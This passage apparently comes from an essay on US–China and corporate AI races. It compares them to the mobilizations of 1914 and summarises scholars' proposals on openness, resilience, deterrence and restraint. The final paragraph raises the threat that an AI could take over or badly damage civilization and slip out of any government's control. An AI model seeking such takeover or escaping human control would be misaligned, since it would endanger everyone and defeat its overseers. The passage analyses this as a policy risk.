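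Scholars who share these worries disagree about what to do. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both write in the same collection as Fearon. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. The events of 1914 support both concerns, since governments mobilized in secret and rushed their decisions that July.

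Others would try to reduce the fear of falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces in the Cold War. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers threaten to attack the AI projects of any rival that comes close to dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead emphasizes mutual restraint and reassurance. A threat to attack could prevent a race if both sides recognized the same limits, but it would also give each side a reason to watch for the moment to strike first.

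Governments that moved first in 1914 controlled the armies they sent. According to a 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, two barely controlled AI races are under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Mateusz warns that an AI might be able to take over or badly damage civilization without being able to deliver victory to any country. A government that rushed to be first and neglected safety work to save a few months could then produce a system that neither side controlled.
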